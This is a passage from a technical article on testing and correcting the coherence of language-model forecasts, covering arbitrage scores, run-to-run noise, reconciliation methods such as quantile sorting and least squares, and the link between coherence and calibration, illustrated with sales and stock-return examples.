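These three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 returns. The model probably counted the past days in each range and miscounted at least once, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. Consistent with this, incoherence fell when the prompt included the number of past days in each bin and rose sharply when it told the model to count them itself. A contradiction between forecasts can therefore come from a counting error rather than from two different views of the market.

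The other 14 models answered each question once. Mean profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence also separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did in pairwise comparisons, where 101 of the 105 pairs differed significantly in profit and 32 in Brier score. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is automatic, because incoherent answers always contain some squared error that a coherent set would avoid.

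Questions that link two quantities exposed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added 16 joint events, such as both stocks rising by more than one standard deviation, the profit increased by 0.0024. To rule out an effect of the number of events, they also compared sets of eight events each. In some sets, four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, while in others the four joint events did not complete any such sum. The sets with a complete sum had profits 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. A tester who can ask only a few questions should therefore choose ones that complete a sum before adding unrelated ones.

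The experiment also covered returns on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. Nobody can score these forecasts for accuracy yet, but their mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the figure for the next day. The three are too close to show that incoherence grows with the forecast horizon. The long-range prompts also had extra instructions, which may explain some of the increase over the next-day figure.

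### Small changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven remarks to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the remarks significantly increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

A remark like the last one could do this by moving every answer toward the same number. If it moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, the probabilities of an event and its complement will total 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = 104% instead of 100%. Relevant information can also increase incoherence. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot. A coherence score therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it, and if the system's users add their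 own remarks, some of the test prompts should include them. These results all come from GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may react differently.

Averaging five answers to each question reduced the profit only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar point out that 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and conclude that randomness is not the main cause of the incoherence. This is plausible, but their figures don't prove it. If the remaining 5% were scattered at random, about half of the stock-days would include at least one answer that varied. Averaging can't remove an error that occurs in only one of the five runs. If an answer is 10 points too high in a single run, the average is 2 points too high, and the profit from the averaged answers equals the average profit from the five separate runs. Taking the median of the five answers would remove the error.

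### One session or many

When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding can produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced the profit, but pairing events that had a looser logical connection increased it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast for real-world forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the three models tested broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

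*From Prompts to Posteriors* favours the explanation that the models can apply the rules of probability but do not keep the same forecast from one chat to the next. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, point out that a model can make a joint list of probabilities coherent by "simple arithmetic", so they ask about competing answers separately. A model that knows little about an actor might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 in one session and 60% to 1990 in another. On trivia questions, the total probability given to ten candidate answers tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, a warning sign that asking for the whole list at once could hide.

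Asking for all the forecasts together is a fair test if people will use the model that way. If a manager always requests a single table with every region and quarter, the numbers in that table have to be coherent. Incoherence there is also harder to excuse, because the model had all the numbers in its context. But a model that passes this test may still give incoherent answers to separate questions. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) gave models a few observations of a numerical function and found that asking about its points one at a time produced different beliefs about the function than asking about them all together. If the sales team, the warehouse and the finance office will each ask their own questions, the tester should use separate sessions.

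To find out whether a model is just fitting its later numbers to its earlier ones, a tester can change an earlier answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a way to do this for yes/no questions. The design inserts "yes" or "no" as the model's own answer and then asks a related question, so the two conversations differ by a single word. For the sales model, the tester could insert a 75% quantile of $109 million in one conversation and $125 million in another, then ask for the chance that sales exceed $109 million. If the model answers 25% in the first and 45% in the second, its answer depends heavily on the inserted number, and agreement within a conversation is weak evidence of a stable forecast.

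### Telling violations from noise

A gap between a model's answers to related questions is evidence of incoherence only if it is larger than the variation in its answers to the same question. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measures this variation by repeating a question word for word instead of paraphrasing it, as the main test does.

Variation between runs depends on the model and the probability. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tested forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed, the typical standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for every model, but about a fifth of DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100% over six runs. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked each question five times and found that the answers varied most at middling probabilities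 and least near 0 and 100%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to words, with standard deviations almost always below 5 points. A tester should therefore estimate the spread separately for different ranges of probability.

Summary statistics can make the noise in repeated answers look smaller than it is. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model repeat 6,075 forecasts three times and found that about 96% of the variance came from differences between the questions. But the remaining 4% corresponds to 20% of the total standard deviation. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 points overall, repeated answers to one question would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

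Suppose the sales model puts 27% on sales between $93 million and $100 million, 27% on $100 million to $109 million, and 47% on $93 million to $109 million. These are averages of five answers each, and the gap is 7 points. If a check adds and subtracts the averages of r answers each, and sᵢ is the standard deviation between answers to question i, the gap has a standard error of

√(Σᵢ sᵢ² / r).

With a standard deviation of 2 points for each question, the standard error of the gap is √(3 × 4/5) = 1.55 points. The tester should then allow for rounding. If the model answers in whole percentages, rounding can shift each average by up to half a point and the gap by up to 1.5 points. The remaining 5.5 points of the 7-point gap are 3.6 standard errors.

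Whether that gap is large enough to count as a violation depends on the number of checks. At the usual 5% level, a perfectly coherent model would fail about five checks in 100 by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 100 checks, a gap must exceed 3.48 standard errors to count as a violation, and this one still does. The correction remains valid when several checks use the same answer.

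Paleka and colleagues chose a noise level instead of measuring one. Their test in standard deviations assumes that an answer near 50% varies by 2.5 points and uses a 99% threshold. The test is too lenient for a model whose answers seldom change. Under the same assumptions, the stock-return forecast with the 3.34-point gap would pass easily.

Noise also inflates an overall score. Arbitrage profit can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the tester averages the profit over many sets of answers. If a model's underlying forecast is coherent but each answer varies by 2 points, the profit from a single run of the three sales questions will average 0.009. That is over four times GPT-OSS-120B's average for all 14 events. Since the other models in the stock experiment answered only once, the hundredfold range reflects both noise and persistent contradictions. A tester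 can separate the two by comparing the real score with those of simulated coherent models, as Shah and colleagues did for population estimates.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the two with repeated wordings. Seven models gave the probability of an event directly and, in other sessions, the probabilities needed to calculate it from a hidden cause, such as which fault a pump has. The gap is in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Each question in the noise test had three wordings. If σ² is the average variance of the gap between wordings, then

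persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3.

The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 with one wording per question, but GLM's persistent gap was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. GLM's persistent gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so averaging should help GLM much more than it helps Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps below 2 percentage points before any correction.

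This method treats the effect of wording as noise, whereas Andrews counts it as incoherence. Both approaches are useful, because repeating identical prompts shows whether users will get contradictory answers, and varying the wording shows whether the contradiction will remain if they rephrase the question.

Some contradictions remain however many times the questions are repeated. Zhu and Griffiths tested a model of judgment in which every answer moves toward 50%, much like the pull toward equal shares in people's answers. If 50% has a weight of 20% in each answer, it adds 10 points to each. Two parts of a range then get 20 extra points between them while the whole range gets only 10, so the parts exceed the whole by 10 points on average. An event and its complement will still total 100%, so testing only such pairs would miss the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the answers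 to three separate yes/no questions covering all the possibilities had totals averaging 14 points too high.

### False alarms

A gap larger than the noise can have causes other than an incoherent forecast, most commonly a question with two possible readings. Paleka and colleagues screened more than 500 questions from forecasting platforms for problems such as unclear resolution criteria, and 242 passed. They also had a language model reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. To check the relation by hand, a tester can write down a few possible sales figures and work out how each question would resolve. Repeated answers to an ambiguous question often form two clusters, and the gap disappears once the prompt defines the ambiguous term.

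A wrong answer may also be the exact answer to a different question. In one of Potash's tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. The right answer was 60.5%. The model gave 67.35%, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The question was clear and the error was the model's, but the exact match shows that it used the rate for the wrong group of batteries.

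Two sessions may also contain different information. If the model can search the web, it may find a news story in one session and miss it in another. The question itself can convey information, since asking about sales above $200 million suggests that such sales are possible. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) adds that telling a model to assume a category changes both its instructions and its choices, so two answers may reflect different interpretations. If differences in information cause the gap, giving every session the same documents and background facts should shrink it.

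When the model version changes, the answers to identical questions usually shift at a single date. The tester can detect this by repeating a few control questions at the start and end of the test. Asking the questions in random order also helps, because otherwise all the answers on one side of a check might come from the old version. Andrews and Sarkar used a single provider for each model, which rules out differences between providers but not an update by that provider.

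Software can misread a correct answer, as it did with scientific notation in the unit benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes followed its answer with an explanation containing other probabilities, and 125 of its recorded answers changed when Potash applied better reading rules. Such errors tend to cluster in one model or one layout, and reading the original replies to the failed checks will reveal them. Discarded replies can't have hidden many violations in the stock experiment, since only about 1.2% of the requests to GPT-OSS-120B needed a retry, often because of rate limits.

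### A small test plan

Suppose the manager wants to test forecasts of next year's sales for 20 product lines. For each line, the tester picks three increasing thresholds, a, b and c, from past sales. The model answers nine questions about each line, five times each, in separate sessions. This gives 900 answers and 100 checks. The tolerances below assume that probabilities vary by 2 points between runs and that the model reports them to one decimal place.

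| Check | Tolerance, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| "At most b" and "above b" total 100% | 4.5 |
| "At most a" plus "a to b" equals "at most b" | 5.5 |
| "a to b" plus "b to c" equals "a to c" | 5.5 |
| "b to c" plus "above c" equals "above b" | 5.5 |
| The chance of exceeding the stated 75% quantile is 25% | 10 |

Each tolerance is 3.48 standard errors plus the most that rounding could add. The last tolerance is wider because the stated quantile also varies. Its calculation assumes that this variation shifts the probability by 6 points from run to run, and that the follow-up question uses the average of the five quantiles.

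The tester should replace these assumed spreads with measured ones, but fix the rule for calculating the tolerances before looking at any gaps. If a model's answers jump between extremes, a standard deviation describes them poorly, so the tester should compare medians and report the jumps separately. As a control, the tester can ask one question ten times, split the answers into two groups of five and compare the groups as if they came from different questions. These comparisons should fail very rarely. If they fail more often, the noise estimate is too low.

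With five repeats, the test will detect a true gap of 8 points in a three-answer check about 94% of the time. Ten repeats would reduce the tolerance for those checks from 5.5 to 4.0 points but double the number of queries. Starting with five and rerunning only the failed checks, with fresh answers and two new wordings, takes fewer queries. The tester should also ask all nine questions about those product lines in a single session. If the gap appears only in separate sessions, the manager can get a consistent table by asking for everything at once, but the numbers may be no more accurate.

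## Correcting incoherent forecasts

After confirming a violation, the manager still needs a forecast to plan with. Statisticians have several ways of making incoherent forecasts coherent with the smallest possible change, which they call reconciliation. For some violations, this adjustment lowers the total penalty whatever the outcome.

### Sorting crossed quantiles

Suppose a model gives a 10% quantile of 40, a median of 60 and a 90% quantile of 55. Sorting the three numbers makes the median 55 and the 90% quantile 60, which lowers the summed pinball loss by 2.0 whatever the outcome.

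To see why, we can rewrite the pinball loss of a value q at level τ as

PL(q, y) = max(q − y, 0) − τ(q − y).

Sorting changes only which level each value belongs to. The terms max(q − y, 0) don't depend on the level, so their sum stays the same, and so does the sum of the terms τy. Only the sum of the terms −τq changes, from −83.5 to −85.5. In general, swapping a value a at level α with a smaller value b at a higher level β lowers the sum by (β − α)(a − b), which here is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Repeating such swaps sorts a list of any length, so sorting never raises the sum. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves this for any set of levels.

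The same paper proves that another correction, isotonic regression, also never raises the summed loss. It replaces crossed values with their average, so the median and the 90% quantile both become 57.5. Here it lowers the summed loss by between 1.0 and 3.5, and does better than sorting only if the outcome falls between 56 and 59. It also puts at least 40% of the probability on exactly 57.5, which is implausible for a continuous quantity.

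Sorting also leaves the quantile curve at least as close to the true one as it was before, however the forecaster produced it, as Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) prove in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*. They call the sorted curve the rearranged curve. If the true median and 90% quantile are 56 and 70, sorting reduces the sum of squared errors from 241 to 101.

Sorting can still make a single quantile worse. Here it lowers the median from 60 to 55, so if the outcome is 58, the median's loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5, while the 90% quantile's loss falls from 2.7 to 0.2. A score that gives the median three times as much weight as the other levels would worsen by 3.0 whenever the outcome is 60 or more. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wide class of proper scores for quantiles, including weighted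 ones, can be broken down into simple decisions. For example, suppose extra stock costs a firm half as much as the loss it would prevent if demand exceeds 58. The firm should then buy the stock if its median forecast is above 58. It would buy if it used the raw median but not if it used the sorted one, so if demand reaches 65, sorting will have cost the firm money.

Sorting can make calibration worse. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* gives a repeating sequence in which a forecaster's median and 75% quantile sometimes cross but have the right coverage in the long run. After sorting, outcomes fall at or below the median only 3/8 of the time, and at or below the 75% quantile 7/8 of the time. Each quantile's errors had cancelled out over time, but sorting changed the forecasts only at the steps where the quantiles crossed, so the errors no longer cancelled.

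### Making totals add up

Suppose the sales model forecasts means of 60 for North, 50 for South and 100 for the firm, so the parts exceed the total by 10. Least squares finds the three numbers that add up with the smallest sum of squared changes. It moves each forecast by a third of the gap, to 56.7, 46.7 and 103.3. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, point out that each result is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the original forecast and one-third on the figure implied by the other two, which for North is 100 − 50 = 50.

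The sum of squared errors falls by 33.3 for every outcome that adds up. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the original errors (forecast minus outcome) for North, South and the firm. Because actual sales add up, e₁ + e₂ − e₃ must equal 10. The correction subtracts 10/3 from the first two errors and adds 10/3 to the third, which changes the sum of squares by

−(20/3)(e₁ + e₂ − e₃) + 3 × (10/3)² = −66.7 + 33.3 = −33.3.

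We can treat the three forecasts as a point in space. The points whose coordinates add up correctly form a plane, and least squares moves the forecast perpendicular to that plane, to the nearest point on it. The outcome also lies on the plane, so the original forecast, the corrected forecast and the outcome form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the corrected forecast. The original error is the longest side, so by Pythagoras its square equals the square of the corrected error plus the square of the distance moved.

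This guarantee applies to the distance between the full set of forecasts and the outcome, so the error of an individual forecast can still grow. If North sells 62 and South 40, the sum of squared errors falls from 108 to 74.7, but North's error grows from 2 to 5.3. The same thing happened with forecasts of monthly tourism in Australia, which covered 112 series for regions, zones, states and the country. Nguyen and colleagues started with forecasts from one standard method and found that least squares reduced the average squared error by 2.4% but raised that of the national forecast by 0.7%. Adding up the regional forecasts instead raised the national error by 59%. Yuan and colleagues' warning that coherent answers can be less accurate is therefore compatible with the guarantee, since the answer that matters to a user may be one that got worse.

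A similar guarantee holds for probabilities. In the earlier example of a 75% chance of "at most 50" and a 40% chance of "above 50", least squares changes the forecasts to 67.5% and 32.5%. The sum of the two Brier scores falls by 0.011 whichever event happens.

The guarantee is useless if the rule is false. Suppose a firm has two independent regions, and the correct 95% quantiles are 66.4 for each region and 123.3 for the firm. A program that forced the regional quantiles to add up to the firm's would change the three numbers to 63.2, 63.2 and 126.5, making all of them wrong.

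Practical forecasts often have further requirements. If the firm has committed itself to the total of 100, the tester can hold it fixed and move the regions to 55 and 45. If the forecasts are 2 and 50 for the regions and 40 for the total, plain least squares gives North sales of −2, while a version that forbids negative numbers gives 0, 45 and 45. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers both options. Rounding can make reconciled forecasts incoherent again, because 56.7, 46.7 and 103.3 round to 57, 47 and 103, which no longer add up. *Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem at a German carmaker, where an error of one car can be a large share of the demand for a rare variant, by reconciling directly in whole numbers.

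### Correcting whole distributions

The tester can extend least squares to a full distribution by drawing samples of North, South and the firm together and moving each sample to the nearest point where North and South sum to the firm's total. A second method, conditioning, keeps only the combinations that add up and rescales their probabilities. A third method also moves the samples, but uses the variances and covariances of the forecast errors to change the least reliable forecasts most.

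Suppose the three forecasts are normal, with standard deviations of 6 for each region and 3 for the firm, and their errors are independent. The table gives the corrected means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | North | South | Firm | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 56.7 (4.6) | 46.7 (4.6) | 103.3 (3.5) | Joint samples |
| Conditioning | 55.6 (4.5) | 45.6 (4.5) | 101.1 (2.8) | A joint density for all three forecasts |
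| Weighting by error covariance | 55.6 (4.5) | 45.6 (4.5) | 101.1 (2.8) | Joint samples and the covariance of the errors, usually from past outcomes |

The last two methods agree here because, as Carrara and colleagues explain, they give the same result for normal forecasts. Least squares made the firm's forecast less certain because it gave the vaguer regional forecasts a fixed weight of one-third. Conditioning fails if no combination of sales that the forecasts allow adds up. For example, if the forecasts put all their probability on North selling 59 to 61, South 49 to 51 and the firm 99 to 101, the regions' total is at least 108, which is more than the firm's maximum.

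A language model that answers in separate sessions gives three distributions without saying how their errors are related, so the tester has to assume a relationship. If the tester assumes the errors are independent, each answer counts as separate evidence, and conditioning therefore makes every forecast narrower. But if all three answers rest on the same sales history, they probably share errors, and the narrower intervals are overconfident. The tester can't check for shared errors by looking at the scatter between repeated runs, because an error common to every run doesn't add to the scatter.

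Even a long track record may be too short to estimate the covariance matrix well, because with 112 series it has 6,328 separate entries. Carrara and colleagues show that treating these estimates as exact makes the intervals too narrow, and they propose a method that accounts for the estimates' uncertainty. Their corrected intervals also widen when the original forecasts disagree more. In the example, by contrast, the usual normal method would give the firm a standard deviation of 2.8 whether the gap was 10 or 40.

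### Curved constraints

Some quantities are linked by multiplication or division instead of addition. Revenue, for example, is price times volume. The combinations that satisfy such a rule form a curved surface, and moving a forecast to the nearest point on it doesn't always reduce the error. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) prove in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* that it does if the surface always curves the same way and bends away from the forecast. If the surface bends around the forecast instead, the correction can move the forecast further from the outcome.

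Good forecasts of means tend not to satisfy a nonlinear equation that the outcomes satisfy, and forcing them to can increase their error. Suppose the side of a square plot is equally likely to be 1 or 3 metres. The correct forecasts of the means are 2 metres for the side and 5 square metres for the area, and they are coherent even though 2² is 4. The sum of their squared errors will be 17 whichever side length occurs. Moving the pair to the nearest point where the area equals the side squared gives about 2.22 and 4.95, which raises the sum in both cases, to 17.1 if the side is 1 metre and 17.01 if it is 3.

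In tests on five such surfaces, the condition for a guaranteed improvement held in only 9% to 46% of cases, though reconciling always improved the forecast when it did. Reconciling every forecast helped in 29% to 87% of cases, depending on the surface and the noise. Nespoli and colleagues therefore also estimate the probability of an improvement by treating samples from the forecast distribution as possible outcomes, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that distribution. On most of the surfaces, the best strategy was to reconcile only when the estimated probability was high enough.

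### Constraint or information

If a forecaster uses the same information for every question and reports true conditional means, the forecasts of the parts will automatically add up to the forecast of the total. Separate forecasts usually draw on different information, so reconciliation both makes them add up and brings information from the other forecasts into each one. Nguyen and colleagues separate these two effects by simulating two series that share a hidden cause, along with the total of the two series.

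In one version, each forecast uses only the history of its own series. In the other, the forecast for one part also uses the hidden cause. Besides least squares and covariance weighting, Nguyen and colleagues try a regression that predicts each actual value from all three forecasts and still produces totals that add up. The table gives the sum of the mean squared errors.

| Method | Own histories only | One better-informed forecast |
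| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Least squares | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| Covariance weighting | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Pooling by regression | 8.484 | 3.952 |

When one forecast is better informed than the others, least squares achieves only a small part of the possible improvement because it gives that forecast no extra weight. Covariance weighting does much better, but it uses only how far the forecasts are from adding up. The regression can improve forecasts that already add up, which the other two methods leave unchanged.

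Pooling takes a lot of data. On the Australian series, the best version of the regression, which penalized large coefficients, reduced the average squared error by 9.9%. Without the penalty, the same regression more than quadrupled the error. Covariance weighting raised the average error by 6.0%. It is optimal only if the original forecasts already use all the information in the other series, and these forecasts did not.

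If only one session found a news story about a competitor closing in North, least squares would pull the best-informed forecast toward the rest. The manager would do better to pool the information more directly by putting the story into every prompt and asking the language model again.

### Training for coherence

Developers can also try to prevent violations during training. With quantile models, they can add a penalty for crossed quantiles or build a sorting step into the network. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* tests both. With a language model, they can ask related questions during training and subtract the size of any violation from the reward. The self-consistency loss that reduced drift in multiple-choice answers works similarly.

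Bad forecasts can be coherent, so the reward also has to include accuracy. Otherwise a model could get nearly all of the reward by forecasting every quantity from its long-run distribution and ignoring the news.

Rewarding accuracy alone may reduce incoherence. Training on a proper score penalises incoherence indirectly, because replacing incoherent answers with coherent ones can improve the score whatever the outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes/no questions. They based the reward on outcomes, not coherence. They then ran the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues on questions that resolve as late as 2028.

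On the logarithmic measure, violations of the rule linking "A and B" to its parts fell by 75%, but violations of the rule that an event and its complement total 100% rose by 46%. The main text reports overall improvements of 44% on this measure and 19% on the one in standard deviations, but the detailed results in the appendix give 15% and 4%, which match the scores listed for each check. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers from the news data, so the experiment provides little evidence about quantiles or totals.

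### What a corrected forecast can no longer show

Unreliable models fail coherence checks more often than reliable ones, so a failure is evidence that a model is unreliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of reliable models and 60% of unreliable ones fail a crossing check. If a model is equally likely to be either, a pass raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 69%. If software sorts the quantiles before the check, every model passes, so a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

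Training on the check has a similar but weaker effect. If it raises the pass rates to 98% for reliable models and 90% for unreliable ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is reliable only from 50% to 52%. The training may also have improved the forecasts, but the pass rate can't show whether it did. To find out, the tester needs outcomes or checks that weren't used in training. For example, a developer could train on the check for events and their complements, and keep the checks for unit changes and regional totals for testing. Chandak and colleagues did not train on any of the checks, so their results could still reveal that the forecasts followed one of the rules less well than before.

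Correction also hides how incoherent the original forecasts were. Forecasts of 60 and 50 for two parts and 100 for their total become 56.7, 46.7 and 103.3, but so do forecasts of 80, 70 and 80, which have a gap of 70 instead of 10. Anyone who sees only the corrected numbers can't tell a small gap from a large one. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that quantiles that still cross however much data there is are a sign of a wrongly specified model, and they recommend looking for a more flexible one before relying on the sorted curve.

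The manager should store the raw answers with the corrected ones, along with the prompts, the model version and the correction used. The corrected answers can go into the warehouse plan, but the tester should run the checks on the raw ones.

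## Which miscalibrated forecasters the tests catch

A violation proves that at least one of the manager's sales forecasts is wrong, but forecasts that pass every check may still predict next year's sales poorly. How useful the checks are therefore depends on which faults make a forecaster incoherent.

### What a violation proves about calibration

A violation on one product line doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, because calibration concerns frequencies over many questions, but averages over many lines can. Suppose a model gives two probabilities for each line, one that sales will exceed a threshold and one that they won't. If both sets of probabilities are calibrated, each set's average matches the share of lines on which its event happens, and the two shares must total 100%. If the averages are 55% and 64%, they total 119%, so at least one set is miscalibrated, and the errors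 in the two averages add up to at least 19 points. Kato proves that incoherent averages imply miscalibration for any group of logically related questions.

Violations that cancel out in the average prove less. Kato gives an example with four equally common cases:

| Stated probability of A | Stated probability of "not A" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 150% |
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
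| 100% | 25% | 125% |

Every pair is incoherent, but the average total is 100%. Making each pair coherent would take an average change of 18.75 points per answer. If A happens exactly when the model gives it 100%, the answers about A are always right, and the answers of 50% are calibrated because "not A" happens in half of those cases. Only the answers of 75% and 25%, which make up a quarter of all the answers, are off, by 25 points each. The average calibration error is therefore 6.25 points, and Kato proves that no other pattern of outcomes would make it smaller. An auditor who reported the average violation of 18.75 points as the calibration error would be claiming three times the minimum error that can be proved from the answers.

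In a study planned in advance, Kato applied this reasoning to four classification systems, each on two public data sets. For seven of the eight combinations, Kato could prove a minimum average calibration error from the answers alone. This minimum ranged from 2.9 to 19.4 percentage points. The eighth combination did not qualify for the main study. The systems classified existing items rather than making forecasts, but the method needs only probabilities and the logical relations between them.

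The tests can prove error only in the group of answers as a whole. If the manager cares only about the chance that sales exceed $109 million, she cannot prove that the answers to that question are miscalibrated by asking more related questions, because all the error could be in the other answers. She would need separate evidence that the other answers are accurate.

### What a coherent forecaster expects of itself

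In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who makes a forecast every day and learns each outcome before making the next one. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%". Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster is certain that, in the long run, the share of the events forecast on those days that happen will match their average stated probability. The result also covers intervals, so a coherent forecaster expects its 90% intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time.

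The theorem describes the forecaster's expectations, which may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a median every day, and 80 of the first 100 outcomes are above it. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each outcome had an independent 50% chance of being above the median, so the chance of 80 or more was about one in two billion. A coherent forecaster must still give the next outcome a 50% chance of being above its median. Dawid points out that adjusting such forecasts because of a poor record is incoherent, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that the theory of coherence applies everywhere.

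Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent forecaster can take enough account of its own record to avoid the problem. Dawid had doubted that one could, but had not ruled it out. A simple case suggests why none can. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every day with a forecast below 50% will be wet, however the forecaster adjusts.

The manager can also use a simpler result related to the theorem. If a model gives 90% intervals for 20 product lines, the expected number of intervals that contain the true value is 20 × 0.9 = 18, whether or not the outcomes are related. The manager can ask the model for this expected number in a new session. An answer of 14 contradicts the intervals and suggests that they are too narrow. The rule applies only to the average. If a recession would push every product line outside its interval, a coherent forecaster could give a 90% chance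 that all 20 intervals contain the true value and a 10% chance that none do.

### Six faults in one set of forecasts

The table uses the earlier example of a firm with two regions whose sales are independent. Sales in each region are normally distributed with a mean of $50 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The correct 90% interval is $33.6 million to $66.4 million for each region and $76.7 million to $123.3 million for the whole firm. Each row adds one fault to an otherwise correct forecaster.

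| Fault | Faulty 90% interval | Actual coverage | Check that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value is 20% too high | Firm: 92 to 148 | 71% | None |
| Every spread is half as wide as it should be | Firm: 88 to 112 | 59% | None in a single sitting |
| The firm has the same percentage margin as the regions | Firm: 67 to 133 | 98% | Spread of the total, but only if the model also states how the regions are related |
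| North alone is too high by 10 | North: 44 to 76 | 74% | Means of the parts and the total |
| The model divides by an exchange rate of 0.90 instead of multiplying | Firm, in euros: 85 to 137 | 64% | Unit conversion |
| The model ignores the tails | Firm: 87 to 113 | 63% | Usually none, but the ratio of interval widths gives a warning |

A coherence check can catch a fault only if the fault affects related answers differently. Raising every value by 20% gives means of 60, 60 and 120, and the first two still add up to the third. If this year's sales are $95 million, the model will also forecast growth of 26%, which agrees with its forecast of $120 million. A manager who knows the business would find that growth rate hard to believe, but coherence alone gives no reason to reject it.

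If the model halves every spread, its standard deviations are 5 for each region and 7.1 for the firm, which are still consistent with each other if the regions are independent. But the fault can show up when the model revises its forecasts. Suppose news in the first half of the year should remove half of the true variance of 200 in the firm's sales. If the model revises its mean correctly, the revision has a variance of 100, but the model's stated variance falls by only 25, from 50 to 25. The two amounts should be equal, and the first is four times the second. With ten independent revisions, a test at the 5% level would detect this about 92% of the time. It would miss the fault if the model also reacted to news only half as strongly as it should, because the revisions would then have a variance of 25.

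In the third row, the model gives a margin of 33% for each region and for the firm. These forecasts are coherent if the regions always move together. If the model also states that the regions are independent, the firm's standard deviation has to be 14.1 instead of 20, so the check fails.

The error in North is easy to find because the regional means, 60 and 50, add up to 110, but the firm's mean is 100. If the model had forecast the firm's total by adding up the regions, the total would have included the error and there would have been no violation. Similarly, the check detects the exchange-rate slip only if the model makes it in one session and not in the other.

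The last row describes a model that considers only the middle 70% of possible outcomes and treats them as the whole distribution. Its 90% interval covers 0.9 × 70% = 63% of outcomes, and its 99% interval, 86 to 114, covers 69%. The 99% interval is only 1.14 times as wide as the 90% interval, compared with 1.57 times for a normal distribution. The low ratio is a reason to look again, but a forecaster could coherently believe in a distribution with such short tails. Joint scenarios for the regions might show that the model's forecasts are incoherent. If the model cuts off each region's tails in the same way, the total for independent regions can range from 79 to 121, while its forecast for the firm ranges only from 85 to 115.

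### Overconfident intervals

Measured coverage suggests that language models have the faults in the second and last rows. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave the ends of each interval as whole powers of ten. Across several small models from 2024 and 2025, intervals meant to contain the answer 99% of the time contained it only about 65% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. For the last row, Epstein and colleagues built the intervals from the probabilities the model assigned internally to each power of ten.

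| Requested level | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of stated intervals | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Coverage of intervals from internal probabilities | 85% | 89% | 90% |

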